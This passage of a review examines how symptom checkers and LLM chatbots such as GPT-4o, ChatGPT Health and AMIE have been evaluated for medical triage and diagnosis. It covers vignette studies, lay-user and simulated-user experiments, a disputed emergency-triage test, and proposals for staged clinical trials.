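A related problem with developers' own tests is that the people choosing the cases may know what the tool does well. In the best-known example, Babylon announced in 2018 that its system had scored 81% on questions like those in the qualifying exam for British GPs, above the average pass mark of 72%. Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong replied in *The Lancet* that the company's study offered no convincing evidence that the system would do better than doctors in any realistic situation. They noted, among other things, that doctors had entered the cases, although the product was meant for laypeople.

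Nobody can now check one of Babylon's later evaluations, a report on the company's own website that is no longer available. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues found that it was the only study in earlier reviews that seemed to have used a panel of physicians to set the reference diagnosis. Babylon filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

### Laypeople with a chatbot

Bean and colleagues tested whether members of the public could get a chatbot's knowledge out of it. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant read up to two of the ten scenarios and imagined having the symptoms. They then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named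 the conditions that had influenced the choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for every scenario. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the combined list.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
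|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model given the whole scenario chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone. They named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in no more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If chatbot users named one in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

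Participants left out facts that the models needed, which helps explain why the models named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of conversations. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better at choosing among the suggestions than if they had picked at random.

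The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

Part of the gap between the models and the participants may come from scoring. An answer counted as correct if it named one correct condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The match rule compared spelling, allowing a 20% difference in characters, so it could have rejected correct answers written in lay terms, but it wrongly rejected only two of the 200 answers the researchers checked by hand. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because everyone filled in the same form.

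The three models Bean and colleagues tested are from 2024 and much weaker than current ones. The team expects newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but is unsure whether users would benefit. The SymptomAI study gives some reason for optimism, because a model that interviewed users was more accurate than one that let them lead the conversation. The participants in Bean's study also weren't ill. A person in pain might describe the symptoms better than someone reading about them, or might be too frightened to describe them well.

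### Simulated users

Testing with real people is slow, so many researchers have a language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the real participants' rates.

The simulation also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers fitted a line relating real users' scores on each scenario to simulated users' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference in the simulation corresponded to a 10-point difference among people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and close to zero or negative for conditions. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but the simulated users also varied much less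 than people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

Vatanparvar and colleagues' test also depends on simulated patients. They ran ten models through 1,200 conversations, and the share that passed on triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Clinicians reviewed the patient profiles and conversations for realism, and a jury of language models scored them. This is good evidence that the models differ, but a conversation can look realistic to a clinician and still omit the mistakes that real users make. A comparison with human users, like the one Bean and colleagues ran, would directly test whether the simulated patients omit those mistakes.

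### ChatGPT Health and four emergency vignettes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested its advice on 60 vignettes, as reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote each of 30 scenarios twice, once with symptoms and history alone and once with added findings such as blood results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered false reassurance or alarm, which made 16 versions of each vignette and 960 responses. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level of urgency.

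| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Responses with the correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The system therefore underrated the urgency of 51.6% of responses about emergencies. (Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues cite the study as finding that the tool overrated 35% of minor cases and underrated 48% of emergencies, but those are roughly the shares it got right. The abstract, which puts both percentages after the word "failures", is easy to misread.)

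The 51.6% error rate comes from two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the system made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling all six emergencies would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the system misses emergencies among its users, because that depends on which emergencies they have.

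Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the way the test asked for answers also affected the result. The original prompt told the model to answer with one of four letters and not to ask questions. The researchers ran the basic version of the same 60 vignettes through six leading models in four formats, but did not test ChatGPT Health.

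| Format | Advice within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Urgency underrated, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer in free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the error rate on emergencies tripled between the first format and the third. All the free-text errors were answers that graders classed as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or they couldn't take one. The scale has no level for "today", so a grader must choose between a level that is too slow and one that is too urgent. Free-text answers may also be only the first step in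 a conversation. In 60% of these answers, the advice to escalate depended on information the model didn't have.

Letter answers don't always improve the models' scores, either. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma vignette, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and none of 25 letter answers. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats. The first version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores triage performance, but the researchers withdrew that general claim after the larger test.

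The two groups also disagree about the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues think no experienced clinician would delay this patient's care. The single clinician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues doubted that a patient who could still speak in full sentences needed to go to the emergency department. If the clinician is right, much of the 51.6% comes from an error in the reference answer.

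The reply does not address two other findings. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when a friend or relative gave an opinion, compared with 3.3% when none did. The system's banner for a suicide crisis line also appeared unpredictably. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 when normal blood results were added.

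Newer models still make such errors. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory answers, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### What happens after the advice

Correct advice helps only if people follow it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 53% of patients a tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them may not have needed to go. The tools in the review underrated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of assessments, though the 2% figure may reflect a narrower definition that counted only potentially harmful errors. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event due to the tool, but they were too small to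 rule out rare ones. Even 877 assessments without an event are compatible with a rate of about one in 290.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the studies by Bean's and Ramaswamy's groups, Ranji calls real-world triage the litmus test for these tools and says that human clinicians currently do better at it. A study at a Boston clinic has since tested a chatbot, AMIE, with real patients, though on diagnosis rather than triage. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) described the study in a March preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, and *The Lancet* published it in October 2026. Many of the researchers work for Google, which developed AMIE.

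Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and then listed possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every chat live and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. The doctor or nurse practitioner at the appointment received the transcript. Of the 100 patients who finished a chat, 98 attended their appointment. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's list worked out the final diagnosis from the medical records.

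AMIE put the final diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75% and in its top seven in 90%. The match rule was fairly lenient, since very close suggestions also counted. Other physicians, who didn't know which list came from whom, rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinicians, who had been able to examine the patients. The clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

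The reference diagnosis was not fully independent of the chatbot. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it depended on a clinician's judgement. Most of the clinicians who filled in the survey had read AMIE's list before the appointment, and any influence from the list would have raised AMIE's score. Accuracy tended to be higher for the 52 patients without a confirming test, but that could also be because they had simpler complaints.

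No supervisor had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but with 100 chats, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3.6%. The patients were also low-risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Participants needed a computer and good enough English, and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients.

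Citing the published version, Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that a doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because a possible cancer diagnosis had made the patient anxious. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats, compared with three mentioned in the preprint. Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits.

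Schaekermann (2026) announced the results for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish whether AMIE improved the visits. The researchers say the evidence does not yet support using AMIE for diagnosis or triage without supervision. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, made the same point to Hits Radio and called for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care.

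### From vignettes to clinical trials

Kopka and Feufel set out a sequence of tests in their Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF). Researchers first define who will use the tool and for what decision, then choose representative vignettes and agree on the answers. They try the vignettes on a few tools and drop any that tools with good scores on the rest are no more likely to get right than tools with poor scores. Testers then enter the final set into every tool. Tools that do well go on to user studies with laypeople and finally to clinical trials, in three phases like those for a new drug.

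They keep vignettes because clinical trials are expensive, and a cheap test that identifies the tools most likely to succeed would save money and spare patients from poor tools. Vignettes are also the only practical way to give dozens of tools the same cases. Kopka's slides arrange the methods from expert-written vignettes, which offer the most control, to use in real care, which is the most realistic.

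Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues accept vignettes for developing a product, which they compare to bench testing, but not for confirming that it is accurate. They take the same view of studies of clinic patients. To confirm accuracy, they want studies of people at home that use their delayed reference standard, and they don't think newer technology changes this requirement. Kopka and Feufel are closer to them on the value of vignettes than it may appear, since they also consider vignette results preclinical.

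Whether vignettes are a good filter is less certain. In the study by Bean and colleagues, Command R+ was the least accurate of the three models when given the whole scenario but named a relevant condition most often in conversation. The differences in conversation were small enough to be due to chance, and three models are too few to tell. A low score is probably more informative than a high one, because a tool that misses a disease when it has all the facts is unlikely to find it with fewer. SCARF lets developers improve a tool after a poor result and retest it the same way. If they reuse the vignettes, they will gradually fit the tool to them, so the last round should use new ones.

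Clinical trials would face the same shortage of emergencies as the accuracy study. Suppose 20% of people with an emergency stay at home too long, and a good tool would halve that share. A trial would need about 200 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If emergencies make up 0.5% of episodes, that means about 40,000 episodes per group. The SymptomAI study suggests that recruiting on roughly this scale is feasible. Finding out what happened to people is harder, and few of that study's participants reported a usable diagnosis.

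Developers have little obligation to go that far. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues note that regulators currently class symptom checkers as low-risk devices. European rules would require clinical investigations if the tools were reclassified as high-risk. The US Food and Drug Administration generally chooses not to enforce its device requirements for them.
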